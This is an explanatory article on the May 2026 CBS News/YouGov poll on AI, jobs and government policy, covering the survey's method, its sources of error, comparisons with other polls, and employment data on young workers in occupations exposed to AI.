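# The May 2026 CBS News poll on AI, jobs and government policy

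## What the poll asked, whom it asked and what they answered

On May 13–15, 2026, the American broadcaster CBS News and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults in the United States, in part about artificial intelligence (AI). Sixty-five percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Two-thirds thought that US government policy probably or certainly would not ensure the appropriate use of AI. *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), CBS News' report on the results, opens with these two findings and also covers what people think AI companies are trying to achieve.

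Most of the respondents had probably used AI. Three months earlier, in a poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used it and that 23% used it regularly. CBS News also reported that, over the past year, a majority had expected AI to lead to job losses.

### The questions and the toplines

CBS News (2026) published the exact wording of the questions and the toplines, meaning the share of the whole sample that gave each answer. The AI questions are numbered 29 to 31.

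Question 29 asked whether AI will increase, decrease or have no impact on "the number of jobs available in the U.S." Sixty-five percent chose decrease, 18% increase and 17% no impact. The question didn't specify when the change would happen or how large it would be, so a respondent who expected a slight dip by 2040 and one who expected mass unemployment within a year would have given the same answer.

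Question 30 asked, "In general, do you think U.S. government policy will, or will not ..." Of the four possible answers, 47% of respondents chose "probably will not" and 20% "certainly will not", about two-thirds in total. Another 26% chose "probably will" and 6% "certainly will". (The figures add up to 99% because of rounding.) CBS News did not define "appropriate" or say which part of the government it meant, so respondents had to interpret both for themselves.

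In question 31, CBS News asked, yes or no, whether "AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to" do each of four things. Seventy-eight percent said yes to companies giving themselves more power, 78% to replacing human workers with AI, 71% to making scientific and medical advances, and 68% to making people's tasks easier. Respondents could say yes to all four, and on average they said yes to about three.

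CBS News also published crosstabs, tables that break down the answers by gender, age, ideology, party and race, and further divide white respondents by education.

### How YouGov picks its respondents

YouGov interviews people from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. Any adult can join, according to YouGov's *Methodology*, but only invited members can take a particular survey, and they can take it only once. Members earn points for their time. *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), from the science magazine Undark, reports that a short survey earns 500 to 1,000 points and that 25,000 points buy a $15 gift card, so a short survey pays roughly 30 to 60 cents.

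CBS News described its sample only in general terms, as representative of adults nationwide. YouGov (2026) gives more detail in a basic account of its matching method. The company first draws a random "target sample" from a list that represents the whole population. For each person in that sample, it looks for one or more members of its own panel who are similar on a large set of variables from consumer and voter databases, and it interviews those members instead. If the target sample contained, say, a 52-year-old woman with a college degree who votes regularly, YouGov would look for a panel member who roughly fits that description. The method works to the extent that people who are similar in the databases also have similar opinions, including on subjects that no database covers.

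After the interviews, YouGov weighted the responses, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matched the population on known traits. If a group makes up 20% of adults but only 10% of the sample, each member gets a weight of about 2. It weighted by gender, age, race and education, using Census Bureau surveys, and by 2024 presidential vote. The weights ranged from 0.1 to 5.0, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted fifty times as much as the least heavily weighted.

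YouGov also discards interviews. In a March 2026 poll on the same panel, for example, UMass Lowell (2026) removed 194 of 1,286 completed interviews (15%) for poor data quality and another 92 in the matching, leaving a final sample of 1,000. CBS News gave no comparable count for its poll.

### How accurate opt-in samples are

The main alternative is a probability panel, a pool of survey takers whom the pollster recruits by random selection, often from a list of home addresses. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has a panel of about 10,000 people. Undark reported that in one annual recruitment, Pew mailed letters to 13,500 random addresses, received around 4,000 responses, invited a quarter of the respondents to join, and ended with 933 new members. Recruiting this way is slow and expensive. Sunshine Hillygus, a political scientist at Duke University, told Undark that a short opt-in survey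 can cost as little as $1 per response, while a high-quality random sample can cost 50 to 500 times as much.

The best test of whether the extra money improves accuracy is a Pew study from 2023, whose main results appear in Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. In the summer of 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults, about 5,000 from each of three probability panels (including its own) and three opt-in sources. It weighted all six samples in the same way and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from official records and large federal surveys, on matters such as voting, health and work. On average the opt-in samples missed the benchmarks by 5.8 percentage points and the probability panels by 2.6. Even the best opt-in sample was off by 5.0 points, compared with 3.0 for the worst probability panel. But all three probability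 panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, presumably because civically engaged people are more willing to join. Pew masked the suppliers' names, so the study gives no separate score for YouGov.

The opt-in errors were much larger for some groups. In the chapter on subgroups in Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, the average error was 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, but only 2.6 for people 65 and over, about as low as a probability panel's.

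Pew traced much of the problem to "bogus respondents", people who click through a survey for the reward and make little effort to answer truthfully. Between 6% and 9% of the opt-in respondents claimed to have received three or four kinds of government benefit in the past year, which is true of 0.1% of US adults. Eight percent answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, against 1% on the probability panels. The share was 15% among opt-in respondents who gave their age as under 30 and 19% among those who called themselves Hispanic. This is probably because people who answer falsely on everything else also answer falsely about their age and ethnicity, perhaps because pollsters are short of young and Hispanic respondents and seldom screen them out. Pew does not conclude that young or Hispanic people are careless survey takers. Weighting cannot fix the problem because it relies on the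 same false answers, so a pollster who lacks young respondents gives extra weight to anyone who claims to be young.

YouGov has been involved in two such cases. In December 2023 a poll it conducted with *The Economist* found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that when Pew asked its own panel the same question, word for word, 3% agreed. The gap extended beyond fringe beliefs, with 48% of the young adults in the opt-in poll opposing legal abortion in all or most circumstances, against 23% in Pew's. YouGov's chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, told Undark that the company had relaxed its standards for people under 30 to get enough of them, that it should have excluded about half of that group, and that it had since tightened the rules.

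The second case came to light in March 2026, two months before the CBS News poll. The Bible Society, a British charity, withdrew a report of rising church attendance after YouGov found fraudulent responses in the 2024 survey behind it. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* (2026), YouGov said it had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures effectively and the fraud had made "a few points difference to the key result". It added that false respondents do the most damage in hard-to-reach groups, where genuine respondents are scarce. YouGov would repeat the survey with tighter controls, as NatCen's *No revival in sight* also noted.

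Rivers also defends opt-in polling more broadly, arguing that random sampling no longer exists in the form textbooks describe. He told Undark that a good response rate for a randomized poll is now about 2%, and that the few who respond may differ from the many who do not, however randomly the pollster chose them. He also pointed to YouGov's record in forecasting elections, and Pew itself grants that opt-in polls can forecast elections about as well as other polls. Courtney Kennedy, who led Pew's work on survey methods until 2026, says the main benefit of random recruitment today is security, because a person out to collect rewards cannot volunteer for a panel that admits only people who received a letter. Rivers' main point, that response rates are low, does not address that benefit. The election record answers Kennedy's argument only in part, because election polls measure a choice that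 past votes predict well, and YouGov weights by past vote.

It is hard for an outsider to establish how much fraud remains on YouGov's panel. In *Reality Report*, the company's chief executive, Stephan Shakespeare (2026), put it at 0.6%, against as much as 16% in the wider industry, based on YouGov's own comparison of 12 panel providers. He stressed that YouGov owns its panel, follows each member's answers over years and scores them on more than 600 indicators. That is a real difference from the marketplaces where many pollsters buy respondents by the batch. For *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, the newest large test of ways to catch such respondents, Pew methodologist Andrew Mercer (2026) used a sample of 11,114 from one of those marketplaces. Seven percent said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, and 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station.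 Removing everyone who failed that question or any of three similar traps cut the first group to 1%, so screening can help a great deal. However, Mercer noted that two common checks, for people who answer too fast and for people who keep choosing the same answer, miss most bogus respondents. YouGov uses both, among others.

These problems cast more doubt on the CBS News crosstabs, especially the results for respondents under 30 and Hispanic respondents, than on the two headline findings. The 67% who doubt the government would be a minority only if the sample were wrong by more than 17 points, about three times the average error in Pew's opt-in samples. Those samples did overstate the receipt of food stamps by 16 points, but errors of that size arose where careless respondents claimed something that few people have. It is hard to see how careless clicking could create a large majority for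 "will not". People who click at random pull every result toward an even split, so removing them would make both majorities slightly bigger. However, Pew's benchmarks are facts about people's lives, and there is no official count of opinions about AI, so the typical error on questions like these is unknown.

### The margin of error

CBS News gave a margin of error of ±2.7 points. The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would move a result in 95 of 100 repeated samples. The published formula is:

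margin = 100 × √((1 + CV²) / n)

Here *n* is the number of respondents. CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, which measures how unequal the weights are. If every respondent had the same weight, CV would be zero and the margin would be 100 × √(1/2,064), or 2.2 points. Unequal weights widen the margin because the result then depends more on who the few heavily weighted people happen to be.

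The weights in this poll had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so CV is 0.8, CV² is 0.64, and the margin is 100 × √(1.64/2,064), or about 2.8 points. The published margin is 2.7, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The textbook margin for a share *p* in a simple random sample is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest at 50%, where it equals 0.98/√n. The formula above rounds 0.98 up to 1. Using 0.98 and a standard deviation slightly below 0.8 gives 2.7.

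Dividing the CBS News poll's 2,064 interviews by the factor of 1.64 gives an effective sample size of about 1,260, the number of equally weighted interviews that would yield the same precision. The Marist Poll (2026), which surveys Americans for NPR and PBS News, interviewed 1,322 adults in one spring poll and reported a corresponding factor of 1.29. Its effective sample size was therefore about 1,025, and its margin of error was 3.1 points. CBS News had 56% more respondents than Marist, but its effective sample size was only about 23% larger.

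The same formula applies to a subgroup, with a smaller *n*. CBS News did not publish margins for subgroups, so the table gives margins calculated from the group sizes for question 30, assuming the weights vary as much within each group as in the whole sample.

| Group | Weighted number | Approximate margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independents | 705 | ±4.8 |
| Republicans | 612 | ±5.2 |
| Democrats | 598 | ±5.2 |
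| Under 30 | 414 | ±6.3 |
| Hispanic | 321 | ±7.1 |
| Black | 252 | ±8.1 |

Republicans' answers are best read as a tie. Fifty-two percent said that government policy probably or certainly will make sure AI is used appropriately, and 47% said that it will not. Each figure could be off by about 5 points through chance alone, and the two errors are linked because there are only two sides to choose from. A sample that happens to include too many confident Republicans also includes too few doubtful ones. The margin of error on the 5-point gap is therefore about 10 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point lead for "will" to a 5-point lead for "will not". CBS News likewise described Republicans as "generally divided".

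The errors of two separate groups are independent, so the margin on the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Democrats and Republicans each have a margin of 5.2 points, which makes the margin on the difference √(5.2² + 5.2²), or about 7 points. Chance could account for any smaller gap between the parties.

These subgroup margins are also approximate because CBS News published the group sizes after weighting, not the number of people interviewed. The weighted figure for Republicans is 612, but their margin would be 5.7 points if YouGov interviewed 500 of them and 4.8 points if it interviewed 700.

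### What the margin leaves out

The margin of error describes how far repeated polls with the same selection and weighting would scatter around their own average. CBS News says an estimate should fall close to "its expected value", meaning that average, which may differ from what the public thinks. If the panel leans 4 points to one side, every repeated poll will lean the same way, but the margin will still be 2.7 points.

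Such a lean could come from who joins YouGov's panel. Everyone on it uses the internet and has chosen to answer surveys there for small rewards. They may well know AI better than others of the same age and education. YouGov acknowledges that weighting "cannot account for characteristics not included" in it, and this poll's weights did not include familiarity with AI. It is unclear whether greater familiarity would make people expect more job loss or less, so the direction of any error is uncertain. AI may also have answered some of the surveys. On May 12, 2026, the day before the interviews began, Kennedy discussed the use of AI to fake responses at scale in Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*. Mercer caught a few such fakes by the prose style of their typed answers. That method would not work on the CBS News questions about AI, which respondents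 answered only by clicking.

Question wording can also skew answers, and question 31 is the most vulnerable because of its yes/no format. Sincere people who are unsure or confused tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias, and bogus respondents say yes out of habit. All four motives may therefore have scored somewhat too high. The bogus respondents, at least, probably had a modest effect. If 7% of the sample, the share in Mercer's test, said yes to everything, removing them would lower the 78% for power and for replacing workers to 76%, and the 68% for easier tasks to 66%.

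The order of the answers can also shift results, because inattentive people favor options near the top of a list. Mercer showed the same answers in opposite orders to two random halves of his sample, and on average across 13 questions, an answer gained 7 points from coming first. YouGov often randomizes the order to cancel this out, but CBS News did not specify whether YouGov did so here. In the published order, "increase" comes first on jobs and "certainly will" comes first on government. If respondents saw them that way, the order worked against both headline findings, and the true majorities are larger. Among respondents under 30, 13% chose "certainly will", against 3% to 5% in each older age group. Young people may be more optimistic, but the same pattern would appear if some people who falsely claimed to be young clicked the first answer they saw.

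The order of the questions may have affected the answers. The same interviews produced CBS News' *Stress, uncertainty as economy views decline*, a report on household finances, gas prices, the conflict with Iran and President Trump's economic policies, which two-thirds of respondents thought were making the economy worse in the short term. If the numbering follows the order of the interview, people reached the AI questions after as many as 28 others, some presumably on these subjects. Someone who has just expressed anger about the administration's handling of prices may be less inclined to credit "U.S. government policy" with anything. Question 30 came straight after the question about jobs, which may have led people to think of job losses as an example of inappropriate use. Only a split test, with the AI questions first for half the sample, could measure these effects, and CBS News reported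 none.

None of the three questions offered a "not sure" answer. Respondents could skip them, but hardly anyone did. Going by the weighted totals, about 10 people out of 2,064 left question 30 blank and about 6 left question 29 blank. Other polls suggest that more people than that had no opinion. On three AI questions in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 9% to 11% of respondents did not know or did not answer in March 2026, compared with 14% to 18% on the same questions a year earlier. When YouGov asked in February how much people trust AI, 58% gave a distrustful answer and 35% a trusting one, leaving 7% who gave neither.

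In the CBS News poll, people with no opinion had to choose an answer, and "probably will not" is an easy choice for someone with no firm view and a general mistrust of government. If 11% of the sample had no opinion and all of them chose "probably will not", removing them would lower the share who doubt the government from 67% to 56%, still far above the 32% on the other side. If they instead divided as everyone else did, removing them would leave a split of about 60% to 28%.

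## The expectation that AI will reduce jobs

Expected job loss is the belief that AI will reduce the number of jobs in the US as a whole. People who hold it may still feel safe in their own job, expect no decline in their own line of work, or think AI is good for the economy. Pollsters have asked about all of these, with widely different results. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but most workers are not afraid of losing their own job.

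### The country, the field and one's own job

In February 2026 CBS News asked 2,425 adults a jobs question worded identically to the one in May, and 62% expected a decrease. Among the roughly 1,030 respondents who worked full or part time, 47% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own field "in the next ten years or so", 36% expected no effect and 17% expected an increase. Yet 80% of workers felt very or somewhat secure that they could stay in their job as long as they wanted. The two shares add up to 127%, so at least 27% of workers expected fewer jobs in their field but felt secure in their own.

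The security question did not mention AI. Quinnipiac University asked a more direct question in a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults, reported in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Seventy percent of all respondents thought AI would decrease job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were very or somewhat concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. That share was up from 21% in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll and 24% in its May 2023 poll.

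Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac University, suggested that people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine being hurt by it themselves. That is plausible, but people's answers about the country and about their own work can also be consistent. If a field with 100 jobs loses 10 of them over a decade, at least 90 of the people in it can keep theirs, and more than 90 can if some of the cuts come through retirement. Losses could also fall heavily on a few large fields, and most workers would then be right to expect no decline in their own. The CBS question about the country has no time horizon, so some people who expected national losses may have been thinking more than ten years ahead.

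Feeling secure in a job is also different from feeling confident about finding another. In the February CBS News poll, 71% of adults thought it would be somewhat or very difficult to find the kind of job they would want. If AI mainly reduces hiring, people who already have jobs could be right to feel secure while being gloomy about the job market.

White-collar and blue-collar workers seem to differ more in their worry about their own jobs than in their expectations for jobs nationally. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce jobs nationally, but 32% of white-collar workers were concerned about their own job, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers. The groups are small, and the 10-point gap is about as large as its margin of error.

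Views on AI's effect on the economy also differ from views on its effect on jobs, since an economy can grow with fewer workers if AI helps them produce more. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 56% of voters thought AI hurts job creation in the US and 21% thought it helps. For the national economy, the figures were 42% and 27%. So at least 14% of voters thought AI hurts job creation without thinking it hurts the economy.

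### Which groups expect fewer jobs

The table shows the share of each group that expected a decrease in the two CBS News polls.

| Group | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 65% |
| Democrats | 66% | 74% |
| Independents | 64% | 68% |
| Republicans | 60% | 56% |
| Under 30 | 61% | 57% |
| 30–44 | 62% | 65% |
| 45–64 | 63% | 70% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 66% |
| White, with a four-year degree | 70% | 73% |
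| White, without one | 66% | 66% |
| Black | 48% | 54% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 60% |

In May a majority of every group expected fewer jobs. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 18 points, well over the 7 or so that chance could produce, and up from 6 in February. The change in the gap has a margin of error of about 10 points because it combines four separate sampling errors, so the 12-point widening is probably more than chance. Quinnipiac University had already found a 17-point gap in March, with 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expecting a decrease. Either the parties moved apart within a few weeks or the February poll happened to understate the difference.

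The parties' different views of the economy under President Trump may not explain the gap, because in February those views had little effect on answers about AI and jobs. That month, 60% of Republicans but only 5% of Democrats told CBS News that the economy was getting better, a difference of 55 points. In the same interviews, the parties differed by only 6 points on AI and jobs.

People with more education and higher incomes tended to be more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. In May, White adults with a degree were 7 points more likely than those without one to expect fewer jobs, a gap about as large as its margin of error. In February, 70% of people with family incomes above $100,000 expected a decrease, compared with 59% of those below $50,000, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Better-paid people may see more of what AI can do with office work. But in the Quinnipiac University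 poll, the richest group, with household incomes above $200,000, was the least likely to expect fewer opportunities (63%).

The figures for Black and Hispanic adults deserve caution. In February, 34% of Black and 31% of Hispanic respondents expected AI to increase the number of jobs, about twice the 16% among white respondents. By May the shares had fallen to 22% and 17%. Those drops are larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size, and no obvious event explains such a large change in opinion over three months. "Increase" is the first answer in the published list, so a fall in the number of careless respondents, who tend to pick the first option, would also lower the shares.

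### How the expectation has changed

The share of respondents expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% in CBS News' February poll to 65% in its May poll. The margin of error on that difference is 3.6 points, so the rise could be due to chance. CBS News surveyed another 2,500 adults between the two polls. Its *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that "big majorities" again expected fewer jobs.

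For 2025 the CBS record is less direct. The results that CBS News published from March 2025 contain no question about the number of jobs in the country, and neither do those from its poll of September 30–October 2, 2025. They do contain two related questions. The share of adults who thought that AI and AI companies would be bad for the economy rose from 45% in March to 57% in the CBS News poll that autumn, while the share who thought they would be good for it fell from 37% to 25%. Among workers, the share who expected fewer jobs in their own field rose from 42% in March 2025 to 47% in February 2026, which is just within the margin. (The autumn figure for this question, 46%, covers all adults, including retired people, so it doesn't belong in the series.)

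Other pollsters have asked about jobs in the same words for longer, and all of them have recorded a rise:

- The Quinnipiac University Poll had 56% expecting fewer job opportunities in April 2025 and 70% in March 2026.
- Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), on research with Bentley University, put the share expecting fewer US jobs over the next 10 years at 79%, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that.
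- Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) gives 71% for June 2026, up from 64% in 2024, for the next 20 years.

Quinnipiac's 14-point jump is twice the size of any other. YouGov, polling for *The Economist*, found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, when 63% expected a decrease. If both are right, most of the shift happened between spring and early autumn 2025, when answers to the CBS question on the economy also shifted by 12 points. This dating is tentative because it combines different questions from different samples. Spring 2025 also appears to have been a low point in Gallup's longer series, so the rise looks steeper when measured from then than from 2023 or 2024.

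### What question wording can explain

In polls from 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce jobs ranged from 62% to 79%. The polls differed in time horizon and in how they treated people with no opinion.

| Poll | Time horizon | Fewer jobs | More jobs | No effect or little difference | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, February | None | 62% | 21% | 16% | Not offered |
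| YouGov for *The Economist*, February | None | 63% | 7% | 12% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | None | 70% | 7% | 18% | 5% |
| CBS News, May | None | 65% | 18% | 17% | Not offered |
| Pew Research Center, June | 20 years | 71% | 5% | 10% | 14% |

The two February polls come close to an experiment, because YouGov ran both on the same panel, about ten days apart, and both asked about the number of jobs available in the US. In the poll for *The Economist*, 18% of respondents chose none of the three forecasts, an option the CBS poll did not offer. The majority answering "decrease" was practically the same size in both polls. "Increase" was 14 points higher in the CBS poll and "no effect" 4 points higher, which together account for the 18%.

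The lack of a "not sure" answer therefore probably did little to inflate the 65% who expected fewer jobs in May. It seems instead to have inflated the 18% who expected more jobs, perhaps because unsure people clicked the first answer. Among people who gave a forecast, 77% expected fewer jobs in the *Economist* poll, 74% in Quinnipiac's and 83% in Pew's, all higher than the CBS figure.

The time horizon should also matter, since more can happen in 20 years than in two. Gallup's and Pew's polls, the two that stated a horizon, recorded the highest shares. Pew's share was lower than Gallup's even though Pew asked about 20 years and Gallup about 10, but Pew offered a "not sure" option. Without the respondents who chose it, Pew's share would be slightly higher than Gallup's. Because the polls also differ in their dates and in how they find respondents, no one can tell how many points of the difference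 are due to the horizon.

Quinnipiac's wording may have raised its figure a little. It asked about "job opportunities for people", which suggests openings, and someone could expect fewer openings without expecting fewer people to have jobs. Its interviewers also read "decrease" first, while CBS News' published list starts with "increase".

Quinnipiac, Gallup and Pew each repeated a question they had asked before, so wording cannot explain the rise within each series. The CBS News opt-in panel also does not seem to have exaggerated the public's pessimism. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers and Pew recruits its panel by random selection, and both found higher shares expecting AI to reduce jobs than CBS News did.

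### Are young people more or less pessimistic?

CBS News reported that younger people in its May poll were less likely than older people to expect job losses, and suggested that this may be because they tend to be more familiar with AI. Other pollsters disagree about whether this age gap exists. The youngest group in each poll is adults under 30, except in Quinnipiac's, where it is Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008), which covers almost exactly the same people. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026) gives the age figures for June.

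| Poll in 2026 | Youngest adults expecting fewer jobs | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, May | 57% | 65% |
| CBS News, February | 61% | 62% |
| Gallup | 75% | 79% |
| Pew Research Center, June | 73% | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 81% | 70% |

Chance accounts for some of the difference between the polls. If Generation Z made up about a fifth of Quinnipiac's sample, as it did in the CBS poll, the margin of error on Quinnipiac's 81% is about 7 points, so the true figure could be close to Pew's 73%. But chance can hardly explain the 24-point gap between Quinnipiac and the May CBS poll.

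The pollsters agree more closely on the direction of change. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, while the share who expected more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Pew Research Center found a 12-point rise in this age group over two years, from 61% to 73%, compared with 8 points among people aged 30 to 49 and 3 points among those aged 50 to 64. In CBS News' own polls, the share of workers under 30 who expected fewer jobs in their field rose from 35% in March 2025 to 46% in February 2026, although these groups are so small that the margin of error on the change is about 11 points. Young adults used to be more optimistic than middle-aged people, but that gap has largely closed.

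Familiarity with AI does not explain this history well. Young people are more familiar with AI. In March 2025, 62% of adults under 30 told CBS News that they used it, compared with 25% of those 65 and over, and 83% said they had a good understanding of it, compared with 49%. Young people were also more hopeful at the time, with 52% expecting AI to be good for the economy, compared with 31% of the oldest group. But if familiarity made people optimistic, the country should have become more optimistic as familiarity spread. Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI grew from 64% to 70% in two years, with increases in every age group, while negative views also grew in every age group. Young adults, the most familiar with AI, moved furthest toward pessimism. Familiarity also cannot explain why CBS News found an age gap in May but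 almost none in February, since young people surely did not become much more familiar with AI than everyone else in those three months.

Comparisons between other groups give mixed support at best to the idea that familiarity with AI makes people less likely to expect job losses. In March 2025, white adults with a degree were more likely to use AI than those without one (49% against 34%), and liberals were more likely to use it than conservatives (50% against 35%). But in May 2026, white adults with a degree and liberals were also more likely to expect job losses. Black adults fit the idea better because they used AI more than white adults (53% against 39%) and were less likely to expect job losses.

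In the Quinnipiac University poll, younger generations were both more familiar with AI and more pessimistic about its effect on jobs. Sixty-four percent of Generation Z said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers (born 1946–1964), and Generation Z was 15 points more likely to expect fewer job opportunities. This doesn't prove that knowledge causes pessimism, because the generations differ in many other ways. Comparing individuals would be more informative, but neither CBS News nor Quinnipiac published answers to the jobs question by respondents' knowledge of AI. On other questions, people who said they knew more about AI were both more concerned and more positive about it. Half of those who knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything, and 40% thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives,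 compared with 22%.

The low figure in May more likely reflects a mixture of chance and bad data. Adults under 30 were 10 points less likely than everyone older to expect a decrease, with a margin of error of about 7 points on that gap. Combining the February and May polls shrinks the gap to about 5 points, barely more than its margin of error. Careless respondents who claim to be young could account for the rest. Pew's study of opt-in samples would suggest that they make up about 15% of the under-30 group. If they picked among the three answers at random, the share of actual young adults expecting a decrease would be 61%. If they all clicked "increase", it would be 67%, the same as for everyone older.

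Pew's June figure of 73% is probably the best estimate for young adults, because this problem affects probability panels much less. That is level with the figure for people aged 30 to 64 and 10 points above the figure for those 65 and over, who will spend the least time in the job market over the next 20 years.

Some of the conflict may also come from treating optimism about AI as a single attitude. YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high*, a newsletter on another *Economist* poll, reports that young adults were more likely than older ones both to believe AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone and to worry about it replacing jobs. Young people have reasons to worry that have little to do with how well they know the technology. In February, 26% of adults under 30 told CBS News that the US job market was very bad, compared with 7% of those 65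 and over, and 75% of the younger group thought it was harder for their generation to get a good job than for earlier ones.

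## What employment data show so far

Employment data do not yet show the drop in jobs that most Americans expect, but they do show that since late 2022 young people have had a harder time getting hired into occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

Talk of AI "taking jobs" can refer to four things. Exposure means AI can do some of a job's tasks. Displacement means particular workers lose their jobs. Slower hiring means employers take on fewer new people, even if they lay off nobody. A fall in total employment means the country has fewer jobs overall.

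At an insurer with 100 claims clerks, all 100 are exposed to AI once it can read claims forms. If the insurer lays off 10 of them, those 10 are displaced. If it instead stops replacing clerks who retire, it can get down to 90 without displacing anyone, but applicants it would otherwise have hired lose out. Either way, total employment falls only if other employers add fewer than 10 jobs. The CBS question concerns only the total number of jobs in the country.

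### Why AI might reduce the number of jobs, and why it might not

The argument for fewer jobs has four premises:

1. AI can do many of the tasks that employers now pay people to do.
2. Employers will use it in place of people, so the same output will take fewer workers.
3. Customers will not buy enough extra output to keep those workers busy.
4. People who lose out will not find work elsewhere.

Good evidence shows that AI can do many tasks, but most jobs also include tasks it can't do. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a think tank that wants the US to adopt AI faster, cites an MIT estimate that AI could in principle automate 11.7% of the labor market. This estimate measures exposure to AI, and employers may also use AI to help exposed workers do more, which would make those workers more valuable.

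Even where AI does replace labor, employment in an occupation can grow, because cheaper output sells better. Suppose AI lets each worker produce *A* times as much, labor is the only cost, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The price then falls to 1/*A* of what it was. How much sales grow depends on the elasticity of demand, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *ε* is constant, sales grow by a factor of *A*^*ε*, and the number of workers changes by a factor of:

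*A*^*ε* / *A* = *A*^(*ε* − 1)

If each worker produces 25% more, the price falls by 20%. Employment then drops by about 11% if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by about 12% if it is 1.5.

Jobs that disappear in one occupation can also reappear in another. ITIF's *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026) gives the example of legal work. If AI makes it cheaper, clients can spend the savings on restaurant meals or home renovations, and those businesses hire. Technology also creates new kinds of work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who studied payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, consider this the strongest way technology complements labor, provided that people have a comparative advantage in the new tasks.

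Both replies assume that people will do the extra work. If AI can also do the new tasks, and do them more cheaply, employers will meet extra demand by using more AI rather than hiring more people. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors attribute continued employment after earlier waves of technology to the "generality of human capability". A weaver who lost work to a power loom could learn to do many things that a loom could not. The more general AI becomes, the less useful that history is as a guide. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that unemployment could reach 20% and that half of junior office jobs could disappear within five years, according to ITIF, which disputes the forecast.

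An economist could still argue that because computing power is scarce, it would make economic sense to reserve AI for its most valuable uses and leave the rest to people. That reasoning is correct, but it guarantees only that people could find some work, which might pay too little for them to take it. ITIF holds that technology has no effect on overall employment after an adjustment period of roughly two years, but it bases this on experience with machines that could do far fewer kinds of work than people can.

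### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed US evidence of an effect comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University. They used anonymized records from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million US workers. To avoid mistaking changes in ADP's client list for changes in employment, they followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could do, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

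Overall employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. The authors see no sign of widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), and this is the gap the authors emphasize. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

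About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed work. Separations (workers leaving or losing their jobs) fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations. In the terms used above, this is slower hiring, not displacement. It would also fit what people told CBS News in February, when most workers felt secure in their own jobs but most adults thought a good new one would be hard to find.

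Two further results suggest that AI contributed to the decline. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its model, Claude, to hand over a task or to get help with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, and did not fall in the same way where they mostly sought help. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most, where employment fell about 19% for the most exposed young workers. Both results are correlations, as the authors note.

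### Other possible causes

Critics have proposed several other causes. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have pointed to interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the spread of remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of juniors. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates, and employers may be reacting to what recent graduates failed to learn at school or college during the pandemic.

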